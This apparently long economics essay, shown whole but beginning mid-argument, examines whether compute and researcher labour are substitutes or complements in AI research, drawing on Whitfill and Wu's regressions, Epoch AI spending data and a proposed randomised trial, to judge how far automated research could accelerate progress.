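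That answer addresses the one-person company but not the history. If the inputs are balanced today, they were far out of balance in 2012, and the CES function has to describe both years.

Past growth in compute could even mean that strong complementarity increases the potential gains from automation. Suppose the inputs were in balance a few years ago, when laboratories had a hundredth of today's compute, and ignore the growth in staff since then. At ρ = −0.4, the extra compute has raised research effort only 3.9-fold, because there are too few people to use it. Adding labour could then speed up research as much as 145-fold before compute became the limit. To argue for a low ceiling, a sceptic therefore has to show both that σ is low and that compute isn't already in surplus. Current spending on compute is good evidence that it isn't in surplus, but that again raises the question of why researchers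 were worth hiring in 2012.

The argument convinced Davidson that ρ must be above −0.2 if the input is measured in raw compute, but the argument depends on that unit.

### Raw compute or near-frontier experiments

Davidson suggests a version of the formula whose input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. If such an experiment must use at least 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run, that number is 100 times the ratio of research compute to the compute of that run. Whitfill and Wu use the same ratio, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The table shows how much the choice of input matters for a hypothetical laboratory.

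| | At the start | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 100 | 100,000 | ×1,000 |
| Compute of the largest training run | 100 | 200,000 | ×2,000 |
| Researchers | 10 | 100 | ×10 |
| Compute per researcher | 10 | 1,000 | ×100 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 100 | 50 | ÷2 |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | 10 | 0.5 | ÷20 |

This laboratory's compute has grown much faster than its labour when measured in raw terms, but much more slowly when measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support. Someone who thinks raw compute is the right measure would conclude from the laboratory's continued success that a shortage of people doesn't cap progress. Someone who counts near-frontier experiments would say that people were never short, and that the record contains no test of the kind Greenblatt describes.

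Davidson guesses that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen slightly over the past decade. Labour grew perhaps a hundredfold, but only about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and the lower quality of later recruits. At ρ = −0.4, if labour rises tenfold while the number of experiments stays fixed, the gain from adding another 10 percent of labour falls from about 5 percent to about 2.8 percent. Compute becomes a tighter constraint, but researchers are still well worth hiring, which roughly matches how laboratories behave. This version also explains why laboratories spend so much on chips even as chips get cheaper, since they need far more compute each year just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

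Davidson, writing for Forethought, observes that algorithmic progress didn't slow as these experiments became scarcer. That is evidence against a bottleneck only if extra labour didn't make up for the scarcity. Whether it did depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured independently of the inputs.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a rate of algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, which is a natural log growth rate of about 1.1. If that pace stayed constant while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The returns to effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles, are then 1.1 divided by the yearly log growth of effort. The table applies this formula to Greenblatt's estimates for raw compute over 13 years, with labour up by three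 and a half orders of magnitude. The calculation for near-frontier experiments assumes that their number halved over ten years while effective labour rose tenfold.

| Unit of compute | ρ | When the weights are equal | Growth in research effort | Implied returns to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 0 | at any time | ×560,000 | 1.1 |
| Raw compute | −0.4 | at the start | ×17,000 | 1.5 |
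| Raw compute | −0.4 | today | ×18 million | 0.9 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | at any time | ×2.2 | 14 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.4 | at the start | ×1.5 | 29 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.4 | today | ×3.4 | 9 |

Every row is consistent with steady progress if the returns to effort have the right value. That value is near 1 in all the rows for raw compute, so the record of past growth can't distinguish ρ = −0.4 from ρ = 0 without a precise independent estimate of the returns.

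The other three rows are harder to accept. They imply that modest increases in effort were enough to keep algorithms improving threefold a year for a decade, which would mean that ideas barely became harder to find. The implied returns are also far above Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9. This is an argument against counting only near-frontier experiments, whatever the value of ρ. It isn't decisive, because the rows are calculated from a low figure for labour and an uncorrected measure of algorithmic progress. With a hundredfold rise in labour and equal weights today, the implied returns at ρ = −0.4 fall to about 3.5. Larger training runs may also have inflated the threefold figure.

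Better extrapolation from small runs would also lower the implied returns. If researchers learned to get reliable answers from ever smaller runs, the number of useful experiments could have grown even as the number of near-frontier ones fell. But a sceptic who accepts this can no longer claim that experiments have to scale up with the frontier.

The data don't even establish that near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments was constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that same year. The two figures may divide up the spending differently, but they differ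 by a factor of 27 on the ratio that defines the number of near-frontier experiments. Being wrong about this ratio by a constant factor wouldn't affect an estimate of σ, but missing a change in it over time would, and no public data series shows whether it changed.

### Biased technical change

Suppose that laboratories published all of these numbers. Past growth still wouldn't reveal σ without further assumptions, because technology changes what each input can do. Technical change is biased when it makes one input more effective relative to the other. For example, better programming tools let one researcher manage more experiments, while a method that needs longer tests makes each chip less useful. The CES function can include such changes by multiplying compute and labour by effectiveness terms, B_K and B_L:

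Y = [α(B_K × K)^ρ + (1 − α)(B_L × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The condition for the cheapest mix then becomes

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(B_K/B_L) + constant,

where w/r is again the cost of a researcher relative to a unit of compute. An economist with perfect records would know K, L, w, r and Y for every year, but not the two effectiveness terms. For any σ other than 1, the economist can pick the value of B_K/B_L that makes the second equation true in each year, then scale both terms until the first equation gives the observed output. The formula fits perfectly with σ = 0.5, and it fits equally well with σ = 2.

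Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that this problem extends beyond the CES function. Even with complete market data for a single economy over time, another production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points" could have generated the same series. Economists had known an earlier version of this result, called the impossibility theorem, since 1965. The result holds unless the economist assumes something about the form of technical change.

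Suppose compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold while researchers became 10,000 times as expensive relative to compute, so that the split of spending stayed the same. The simplest explanation is σ = 1 with no bias in technical change. But if technical change made each researcher 10,000 times as effective relative to a unit of compute, the ratio of effective compute to effective researchers stayed constant. Every value of σ then fits the data, as it does for a laboratory that always has four units of compute per researcher.

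A relative gain of 10,000 is less implausible if part of it comes from a unit of compute becoming less useful, rather than all of it from researchers working faster. The formula with near-frontier experiments is a special case of biased technical change, in which B_K falls in exact proportion to the size of the largest training run. Using raw compute instead assumes that B_K didn't fall in this way. Duplicated work has a similar effect. If parallel experiments overlap so much that a hundredfold increase in compute is worth only a tenfold one, eight orders of magnitude shrink to four, which is Greenblatt's upper figure for labour. Growth data can't show which of these assumptions is right, so choosing between raw compute and near-frontier experiments as the unit requires evidence from inside research projects.

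Economists usually get around the theorem by assuming that the effectiveness of each input changes smoothly over time. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) used simulated data to argue that σ and the bias can then be estimated together, provided that economists model the production function jointly with the conditions for the cheapest mix of inputs. But in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, Stewart and Li applied this approach to consistent data from a single statistical agency on the Canadian economy from 1961 to 2012, and the method had trouble separating substitution from bias. Several quite different sets of parameters each fit the data better than any similar set. Stewart and Li concluded that their results confirmed the impossibility theorem.

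The smooth-path assumption is less plausible for AI research than for the Canadian economy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured logarithmic gain at 2023 compute levels to the change from LSTMs to transformers. An innovation that helps mainly at large scale probably raised the value of compute abruptly, and a trend line would not capture that. There is also much less data for AI research. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies, and had to guess some of the inputs.

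The theorem still allows σ to be estimated from a change in an input's price or supply that is unrelated to technical change, because the response of the mix then reflects σ alone. A fall in chip prices doesn't automatically qualify, because cheaper chips also encourage researchers to invent methods that use more of them.

### The drift was towards compute

Raw compute per unit of labour has risen over the past decade. Automated research would reverse part of that rise if it increased labour a thousandfold on fixed compute. On Greenblatt's figures, the ratio would return to about its mid-2010s level. AI research was making good progress then, which is some reason for optimism, but laboratories were improving much smaller models. Each researcher would be able to run only a thousandth as many near-frontier experiments as today, and if that number has already been falling, no laboratory has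 ever worked with anywhere near so few per researcher. Whether the forecast lies within past experience therefore also depends on the unit used to measure compute.

There is also no guarantee that evidence about abundant compute applies to abundant labour. Greenblatt describes an alternative to the CES function in which more compute always speeds up research, while the benefit of more labour reaches a limit that hardly depends on compute. A simple example is

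Y = √K × 10L/(9 + L),

with today's inputs set to 1. Quadrupling compute doubles the pace at any level of labour, but labour can never raise the pace more than tenfold from today's level. When labour was a thousandth of what it is now, doubling it almost doubled the pace. A laboratory with this production function would have seen decades of excellent returns to both inputs, with the ceiling on labour still ahead.

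Greenblatt considers a model of this kind possible but finds it suspicious that the returns should run out just above the level of today's researchers. Greenblatt compares OpenAI with an imaginary company that has the same resources, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, staff who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should bring a gain of similar size. Davidson replies that there is some evidence for the coincidence, because today's researchers ask for more compute, whereas the slow company's staff might not have time to use what they had.

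Davidson nevertheless regards the slow company as the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. Its staff could still use extra compute to automate the search for architectures or run every experiment at large scale. Evolution produced intelligence through vast trial and error with almost no thought, so a large amount of one input can achieve something with very little of the other. But evolution is an example of compute replacing labour, and a software intelligence explosion needs labour to replace compute.

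## Estimates from wages and chip prices

Economists who can't run an experiment on a company often study how it responds to prices. Suppose better manufacturing makes chips cheaper while researchers' pay stays the same. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will then use more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift gives an estimate of σ.

This method needs only the amounts that companies bought and the prices they paid. It doesn't need a measure of research output, which is a big advantage because algorithmic progress is so hard to measure. But it assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs and that prices move for reasons unrelated to changes in research itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when companies don't minimise costs exactly, their spending still reflects their own view of what each input adds. The estimate of σ therefore depends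 on what executives believe, and it will be wrong if they misjudge how well researchers can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu made the first such estimate for frontier AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

### Where the numbers came from

| Variable | Source | Main guess involved |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (L) | Headcounts from PitchBook, a company database | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
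| Training compute (T) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, summed by company and year | A year without a major model repeats the previous year's figure |
| Research compute (K) | One third of training compute | The fraction is the same for every company and year |
| Wage (w) | Financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is always 40 percent of total pay |
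| Price of compute (r) | Rental rates at each company's cloud provider, per unit of computation | Which chips each company was using each year |

All prices are in 2023 dollars. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. These ranges add up to 25 company-years, although the regressions use 27. DeepMind accounts for 11 company-years, while Anthropic and DeepSeek account for so few that the results depend mostly on DeepMind and OpenAI.

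Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant in the regression, so their estimate of σ comes from comparing each company with itself across years, not from lasting differences between companies in compute per employee. They also assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025. They think this assumption is safe up to 2023 but borderline for 2024, so they repeat the analysis without 2024.

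### Two formulas with opposite answers

The first regression uses the cost-minimisation condition for raw compute:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The slope of the line is σ, which Whitfill and Wu estimate at 2.58. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, xK/T, where x is the number of useful experiments researchers can get from the compute of one full-size run. This version gives a σ of −0.10.

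The table shows both results and the main checks. The first number in brackets is a standard error that allows for correlation between years within the same company. The second comes from simulations in which Whitfill and Wu also added random noise to each variable, with more noise for variables they considered less reliable.

| Data or method | Company-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
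|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

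Using the larger of the two standard errors, a rough 95 percent range is 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. The ranges don't overlap, and both exclude the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. But they are probably too narrow, because standard errors of the first kind tend to be too small with only four companies, and the random noise in the simulations doesn't account for an error that grows steadily over the years. From 2020 onwards, the period most like the present, even the raw-compute estimate is less than one standard error from 1.

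In the model, σ cannot be lower than zero, the value at which the inputs are perfect complements and extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. A negative σ would mean that a company trying to save money would use more researchers per experiment when researchers became more expensive relative to experiments. The estimate of −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero, so Whitfill and Wu read it as a sign of strong complementarity. A small negative estimate can easily arise by chance when the true value is near zero, but it could also mean that the regression is measuring something other than substitution.

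### Why the answers diverge

A hypothetical laboratory keeps its research compute at a third of its training compute. Over some years, both grow a thousandfold, the price of compute falls to a tenth, staff grow tenfold and pay stays the same. The laboratory's compute bill rises a hundredfold and its wage bill tenfold, so compute takes up a larger share of the budget.

In terms of raw compute, researchers have become ten times as expensive relative to compute, and the laboratory has a hundred times as much compute per researcher, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is ln 100/ln 10, or 2. The laboratory has shifted its spending towards compute, the input that became cheaper, as companies do when inputs are substitutes. If the inputs were complements, cheap chips would have made researchers the scarce input, and the laboratory would have spent a growing share of its money on them.

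Near-frontier experiments have become more expensive even though compute has become cheaper. Each one needs a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the old price, so it costs a hundred times as much. The laboratory runs the same number of experiments as before with ten times as many researchers, so each researcher has a tenth as many. A hundredfold rise in the relative price has therefore cut experiments per researcher only tenfold, which makes σ ln 10/ln 100, or 0.5. The laboratory now spends a larger share of its budget on the input that became more expensive, as companies do when they can't easily replace it.

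The same purchases therefore give σ = 2 or σ = 0.5, depending on the unit of compute. When Whitfill and Wu discussed their results on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill agreed with a similar explanation. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which value to use, because both calculations are correct given their unit. The right unit depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, which growth data couldn't settle either.

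### The fixed one-third ratio

Research compute is the study's most important variable, but Whitfill and Wu call it their coarsest because they had no yearly data and relied on the one-third ratio throughout.

A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year does no harm. If true research compute is c times the figure in the data, the first regression becomes

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant − ln c,

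where K is still the figure in the data. When c never changes, it alters only the constant. It can even differ between companies, because each has its own constant. The estimate would also survive a large error in training compute on the same condition. One critic calculated that the study's figures for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 imply research compute worth about $30 million, although OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied with essentially this algebra, but added that such a large gap should make readers less certain, because it shows how poorly anyone outside understands what the companies count as research and training.

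When c changes over time, the regression estimates σ − b instead of σ, where b is the slope of ln c against ln(w/r). Chips have become cheaper relative to researchers fairly steadily, so any steady drift in c would look like part of the response to prices. The table repeats the example of the growing laboratory, in which training compute grows a thousandfold and staff tenfold, but also lets the true ratio of research to training compute change.

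| | Ratio falls tenfold | Ratio stays the same | Ratio rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | ×100 | ×1,000 | ×10,000 |
| Compute per researcher | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
| σ for raw compute | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | ÷100 | ÷10 | unchanged |
| σ for near-frontier experiments | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An economist who assumed a fixed ratio would report the middle column in all three cases. For raw compute, researchers and compute still look like substitutes unless the ratio fell a great deal. It would have had to fall 38-fold for every tenfold rise in the relative price of researchers to bring the estimate of 2.58 down to 1. For the estimate from 2020 onwards, a threefold fall for the same rise in price would be enough. For near-frontier experiments, the same changes in the ratio give estimates ranging from perfect complements to Cobb-Douglas.

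### What companies spend on final training runs

Later estimates suggest that one third was far too low, at least for recent years. The reports about OpenAI in 2024 gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI says outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes the two categories. It assumes that the research cost was spread over two years, for a total of $2 billion, and adds the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion of research and development compute.

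Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it used the likely number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. The total was about $500 million. Most of the $3 billion for "training" must therefore have paid for something else, such as trial runs, synthetic data or models that OpenAI never released.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* adds two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, and converted the compute used to train those models into dollars. The last column of the table shows how many dollars went to all other R&D compute for each dollar spent on final training.

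| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $9.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $7.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $3.4 |

If all of this other compute counts as research, the ratio is 10 to 28 times the one-third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. That probably overstates the gap. Some of the money went to producing training data, and experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the cost. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain because about 40 percent of its final training cost is a guess for one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, close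 to the other two.

These differences between companies wouldn't matter if each company's ratio stayed the same, but OpenAI's has probably changed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Applying the one-third rule to each model would imply that OpenAI used less research compute for GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks total development compute was probably higher.

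New methods of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, explain the change. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that needs $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, it could reach the same performance with $20 million of initial training and the same amount of post-training, but developing those methods required many more experiments. The methods appeared around September 2024, near the end of the period Whitfill and Wu studied. Growth in training compute had already slowed by then, since most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

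Research compute doesn't follow total compute closely either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. Replacing the one-third rule with a fixed share of all chips would be a similar mistake.

If the ratio of research to training compute rose over the whole decade, the raw-compute σ would be even higher than 2.58. But no comparable estimates exist for the 2010s, when DeepMind supplied most of the data and its largest training runs were for very different kinds of models.

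### Training compute on both sides

The one-third rule causes a more serious problem in the second regression. A near-frontier experiment costs as much as its compute, so its price is proportional to rT. Putting the number of experiments and their price into the cost-minimisation condition gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The extrapolation factor x is part of the constant, as long as it doesn't change. Since the data set K equal to T/3, the left side is ln T − ln L − ln 3, and training compute appears on both sides. Subtracting ln T and changing the signs leaves

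ln L = σ ln T − σ ln(w/r) + constant.

Research compute has dropped out of the equation, leaving a regression of headcount on training compute and relative prices. The second version is meant to capture the scarcity of near-frontier experiments, but the number of these experiments is x/3 in every year at every company, so the data cannot show how companies changed it.

In theory, training compute and relative prices should have equal and opposite coefficients. Whitfill and Wu do not impose this restriction, and they take σ from the coefficient on prices. Ordinary regression gives the same σ whether the left side is ln(K/L) or −ln L. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, at a given level of training compute, a company had about 1 percent more staff in years when researchers were 10 percent more expensive relative to compute. This is hard to interpret as evidence about whether researchers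 can replace experiments. The companies were young, and their staff, pay and training runs all grew quickly, mostly because investors gave them more money.

The second regression explains 98 percent of the variation in measured compute per employee, compared with 86 percent for the first, but the closer fit isn't reassuring because training compute is a large part of what the regression is explaining. Whitfill and Wu also argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change σ. This would be a good test if research compute were measured separately. Under the one-third rule, however, an unusually large training run raises measured research compute by the same proportion, so training compute will help to explain measured compute per employee even if the raw-compute version is correct.

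Requiring the two coefficients to match, as the theory does, could give quite a different answer. σ would then depend on how fast headcount grew compared with the cost of training measured in researchers' wages. With OpenAI's log growth rates of about 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute spending, σ would be about 0.65 if spending on training grew as fast as the total and pay stayed flat. Rising pay would bring it closer to 1. This rough illustration uses one company's growth rates and still assumes a constant number of experiments, but it shows that the theory of near-frontier experiments does not by itself imply a σ of zero.

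### Adjusting for better algorithms

The raw-compute estimate does not account for algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, as Davidson and others argue, the effective price of research compute has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Whitfill accepted this point on the forum and repeated the regression, assuming that algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles every eight months. Multiplying w/r by A reduced the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89.

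Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but this elasticity of substitution is below 1 and the others are above it. Taken at face value, the result means the inputs are mild complements, with ρ at about −0.12. It therefore implies a ceiling on progress when compute is fixed, which the original estimate does not.

The adjustment looks incomplete, though. If algorithms make each chip A times as useful, the laboratory's effective compute also rises by a factor of A, so the condition should be

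ln(AK/L) = σ ln(wA/r) + constant.

The regression that gives 0.89 includes A only on the price side. Including A on both sides adds the same growth to the quantity and the price, which moves σ towards 1 but can't move it past 1 if the variables follow steady trends. Under that assumption, the two published estimates together imply a corrected σ of about 1.5, so compute and labour would still be substitutes, but much weaker ones than the main estimate suggests. A cancels out in the near-frontier version because it multiplies both K and T.

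### Do companies face these prices?

Both regressions assume that a company can buy as many researchers and chips as it likes at the measured prices. One critic on the forum doubted this because Anthropic's spending didn't seem to fit the assumption. The critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, an extra one percent of researchers adds about 2.5 times as much output as an extra one percent of chips, and under Cobb-Douglas a company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. The critic thought Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of that ratio.

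Whitfill replied that the best available figures were for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. That narrows the gap, but the ratio falls to 0.16 if research compute includes everything outside the final training runs. Other companies also report spending far more on compute than on staff. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research and development compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on compute in the first half. The critic's guesses about output could be wrong, but if they are roughly right, something other than wages and rental prices must be discouraging companies from hiring.

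Hiring has costs beyond pay, such as the time that experienced researchers spend training new colleagues. These costs would not bias the estimate if they were always the same multiple of the wage. But OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded very quickly since about 2021, and the cost of absorbing each new hire may have risen faster than wages. The relative price of a researcher would then have risen more than measured, and the raw-compute estimate of σ would be too high. In the example of the growing laboratory, a further threefold rise in the cost of a hire lowers σ from 2 to about 1.4. Pay in shares could have the same effect, because Whitfill and Wu use salaries and assume they are always 40 percent of total pay, while the value of AI companies' shares has risen enormously since the 2010s.

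Large buyers of computing power may also pay less than the listed rental rates for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their compute from cloud companies that are also their investors, so they may not pay market prices. If their discounts grew as the companies did, their compute became cheaper faster than the data show, and the estimate of σ is again too high. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the market for AI chips isn't competitive, because Nvidia dominates it, but cite evidence that owning chips costs about as much as renting them.

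Whitfill agreed that hiring costs and bulk discounts could bias the estimate of σ, particularly if they changed over time. Whitfill suggested that adding the previous year's headcount to the regression might account for part of the cost of rapid hiring, and that data on Nvidia's discounts would help address the remaining bias. Whitfill also accepted that σ may have changed as the industry grew. If σ falls as labour becomes more abundant, an intelligence explosion could start and then fizzle out once σ dropped below 1.

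Companies may also buy chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research, and these purchases reveal little about how they do research now. Whitfill and Wu's data exclude such chips because they calculate research compute from the models a company trained. But the data still include training runs that companies make larger partly to sell better products.

### Wages that depend on the companies' own bidding

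A change in price can substitute for an experiment only if it happens for reasons other than the laboratories' own demand. Only a few companies compete for leading AI researchers, and their bids largely determine the wage. If a new method lets each researcher make good use of twice as many chips, laboratories will buy more compute per researcher and offer higher wages, because each researcher is now worth more to them. Wages and compute per researcher then rise together, and the estimate of σ is too high because the regression attributes the whole increase in compute to the higher wage.

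Estimates of σ can also be too low. If laboratories decide for some other reason that they need more compute, their orders can drive up the price of chips. Compute per researcher then rises even though researchers have become cheaper relative to compute.

Whitfill and Wu try to avoid the problem with an instrument, a variable that affects the mix of compute and staff only through their relative prices. They use the general wage for skilled workers where each company is based. A rise in London salaries, for example, makes DeepMind's researchers more expensive even if nothing about AI research has changed. The estimates hardly change, at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments.

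The local-wage instrument may only reproduce the trend that made the original estimate doubtful, because local wages mostly rise over time, as do compute per employee and the relative price of researchers. It also doesn't correct for changes in technology over the same years. In the second regression, the instrument is weak as well, because local wages predict relative prices much less well once training compute is included. The F-statistic, a standard measure of an instrument's strength, is 125 in the first regression but 9.9 in the second, just under the usual minimum of 10.

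Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, judge the findings "inconclusive", partly because of the quality of the data. They also say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute, and the direction of the result depends on that assumption.

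## Experiments that would vary the inputs separately

We can learn little about σ from price and growth data because companies choose their own mix of compute and staff, often for reasons outsiders can't observe. A lottery that gave some research teams more people and others more chips would solve this problem, because richer investors, better ideas and rising pay would no longer explain the difference in their results.

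### A trial with four groups

Suppose a funder recruits similar research teams and randomly assigns each one to low or high labour and, separately, to low or high compute, where high is ten times low. After a year, the funder measures each team's research output, for example by how much it has improved the efficiency of a training method. With equal weights on the two inputs, the CES function predicts the following output, relative to teams that are low on both.

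| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Low labour | 1 | 3.2 if ρ = 0; 2.4 if ρ = −0.4 |
| High labour | 3.2 if ρ = 0; 2.4 if ρ = −0.4 | 10 |

In the Cobb-Douglas case, ten times the compute multiplies output by 3.2 whether a team is large or small. At ρ = −0.4 it multiplies a small team's output by 2.4 and a large team's by 4.1, because the large team has enough people to use the chips. The interaction measures this difference:

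D = ln Y(high, high) − ln Y(high, low) − ln Y(low, high) + ln Y(low, low)

D is zero for Cobb-Douglas, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. In the example with ρ = −0.4, it is 0.51.

The trial needs all four groups. Ten times as much of both inputs may raise output less than tenfold, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If output is research effort to the power λ, D shrinks in proportion to λ, and ignoring this would make the inputs look closer to Cobb-Douglas than they are. Comparing the two balanced groups gives an estimate of λ, and any gap between the two unbalanced groups helps to estimate the weight α. A trial that varied only compute couldn't separate these effects. If the gains from extra chips tailed off, the cause might be too few researchers, or it might be a shortage of ideas that more researchers wouldn't have fixed either.

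### How many teams it would take

Suppose the funder wants an 80 percent chance of detecting complementarity if ρ is −0.4, the value that sceptics borrow from US manufacturing, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the truth is Cobb-Douglas. With n teams in each group and a standard deviation of s in log output, the standard error of D is 2s/√n, so the trial needs

n = 4s²(1.96 + 0.84)²/D²

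The table assumes α = 0.5, λ = 1 and s = 0.5, so a team one standard deviation above the average produces about 65 percent more than a typical one. The costs assume that a team low on both inputs has $1 million a year, half for staff and half for compute.

| Increase in each input | D at ρ = −0.4 | Teams per group | Cost of the trial | Teams per group if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 0.048 | 3,400 | $21bn | 13,600 |
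| ×3 | 0.12 | 550 | $4.4bn | 2,200 |
| ×10 | 0.51 | 30 | $660m | 114 |
| ×100 | 1.88 | 3 | $610m | 8 |

Doubling the inputs is impractical because the trial would need too many teams. By Kmenta's approximation, D grows with the square of the logarithm of the factor by which inputs increase, so the number of teams required falls with the fourth power of that logarithm. Tenfold changes cost almost four times as much per team on average, but they require so many fewer teams that the whole trial costs about one-thirtieth as much. Hundredfold changes save little more and leave only three teams per group, so one lucky team could decide the result.

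The cost depends heavily on the kind of team. If a small team at a frontier laboratory has five researchers who cost $2 million each, and spends as much on compute as on researchers, the tenfold trial needs 3,300 researchers and costs $13 billion. That is more than a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

The assumed standard deviation may also be too low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The top 10 of 38 contributors accounted for 90 percent of the total speed-up. If individual contributions followed a log-normal distribution, the standard deviation would be about 1.9, and the tenfold trial would need over 400 teams per group. Both figures are probably too high, because volunteers differ greatly in how much time they give, and a trial would control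 that. Measuring each team's output before the trial and adjusting for it would also halve the number of teams needed, if earlier and later output have a correlation of 0.7.

### Why a real trial would be harder

Averages over 30 teams can miss the rare discoveries that matter most. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon, a training method that came out of the NanoGPT contest, cut training time by 21 percent on its own. METR found no contribution above 8 percent among the later records it studied. Suppose a team with little compute has a 1 percent chance of a major discovery in a year, and extra compute doubles that chance. Thirty teams would then make no major discovery 74 percent of the time with little compute and 55 percent of the time with extra compute, so the trial would usually fail to detect the doubling.

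The value of some results also takes years to become clear, because other researchers have to build on them first. A funder who doesn't want to wait can choose problems with quick answers, such as the speedrun, where a record run takes under two minutes. But METR points out that the effect of a new pretraining algorithm on frontier models may only become visible after millions of dollars of training. Problems with tests that need little compute are presumably also the ones where a lack of compute matters least. A trial restricted to them would tend to make labour look like a better substitute for compute than it is in the rest of AI research.

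Scoring every team's method on small models raises a similar difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the initial training on text, improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. On a log scale, tests on small models would have captured less than half of the frontier progress. If the missing progress comes mainly from teams with plenty of both people and chips, the trial would understate D. Testing every team's best idea at frontier scale would avoid this, but 120 frontier training runs would cost far more than the research.

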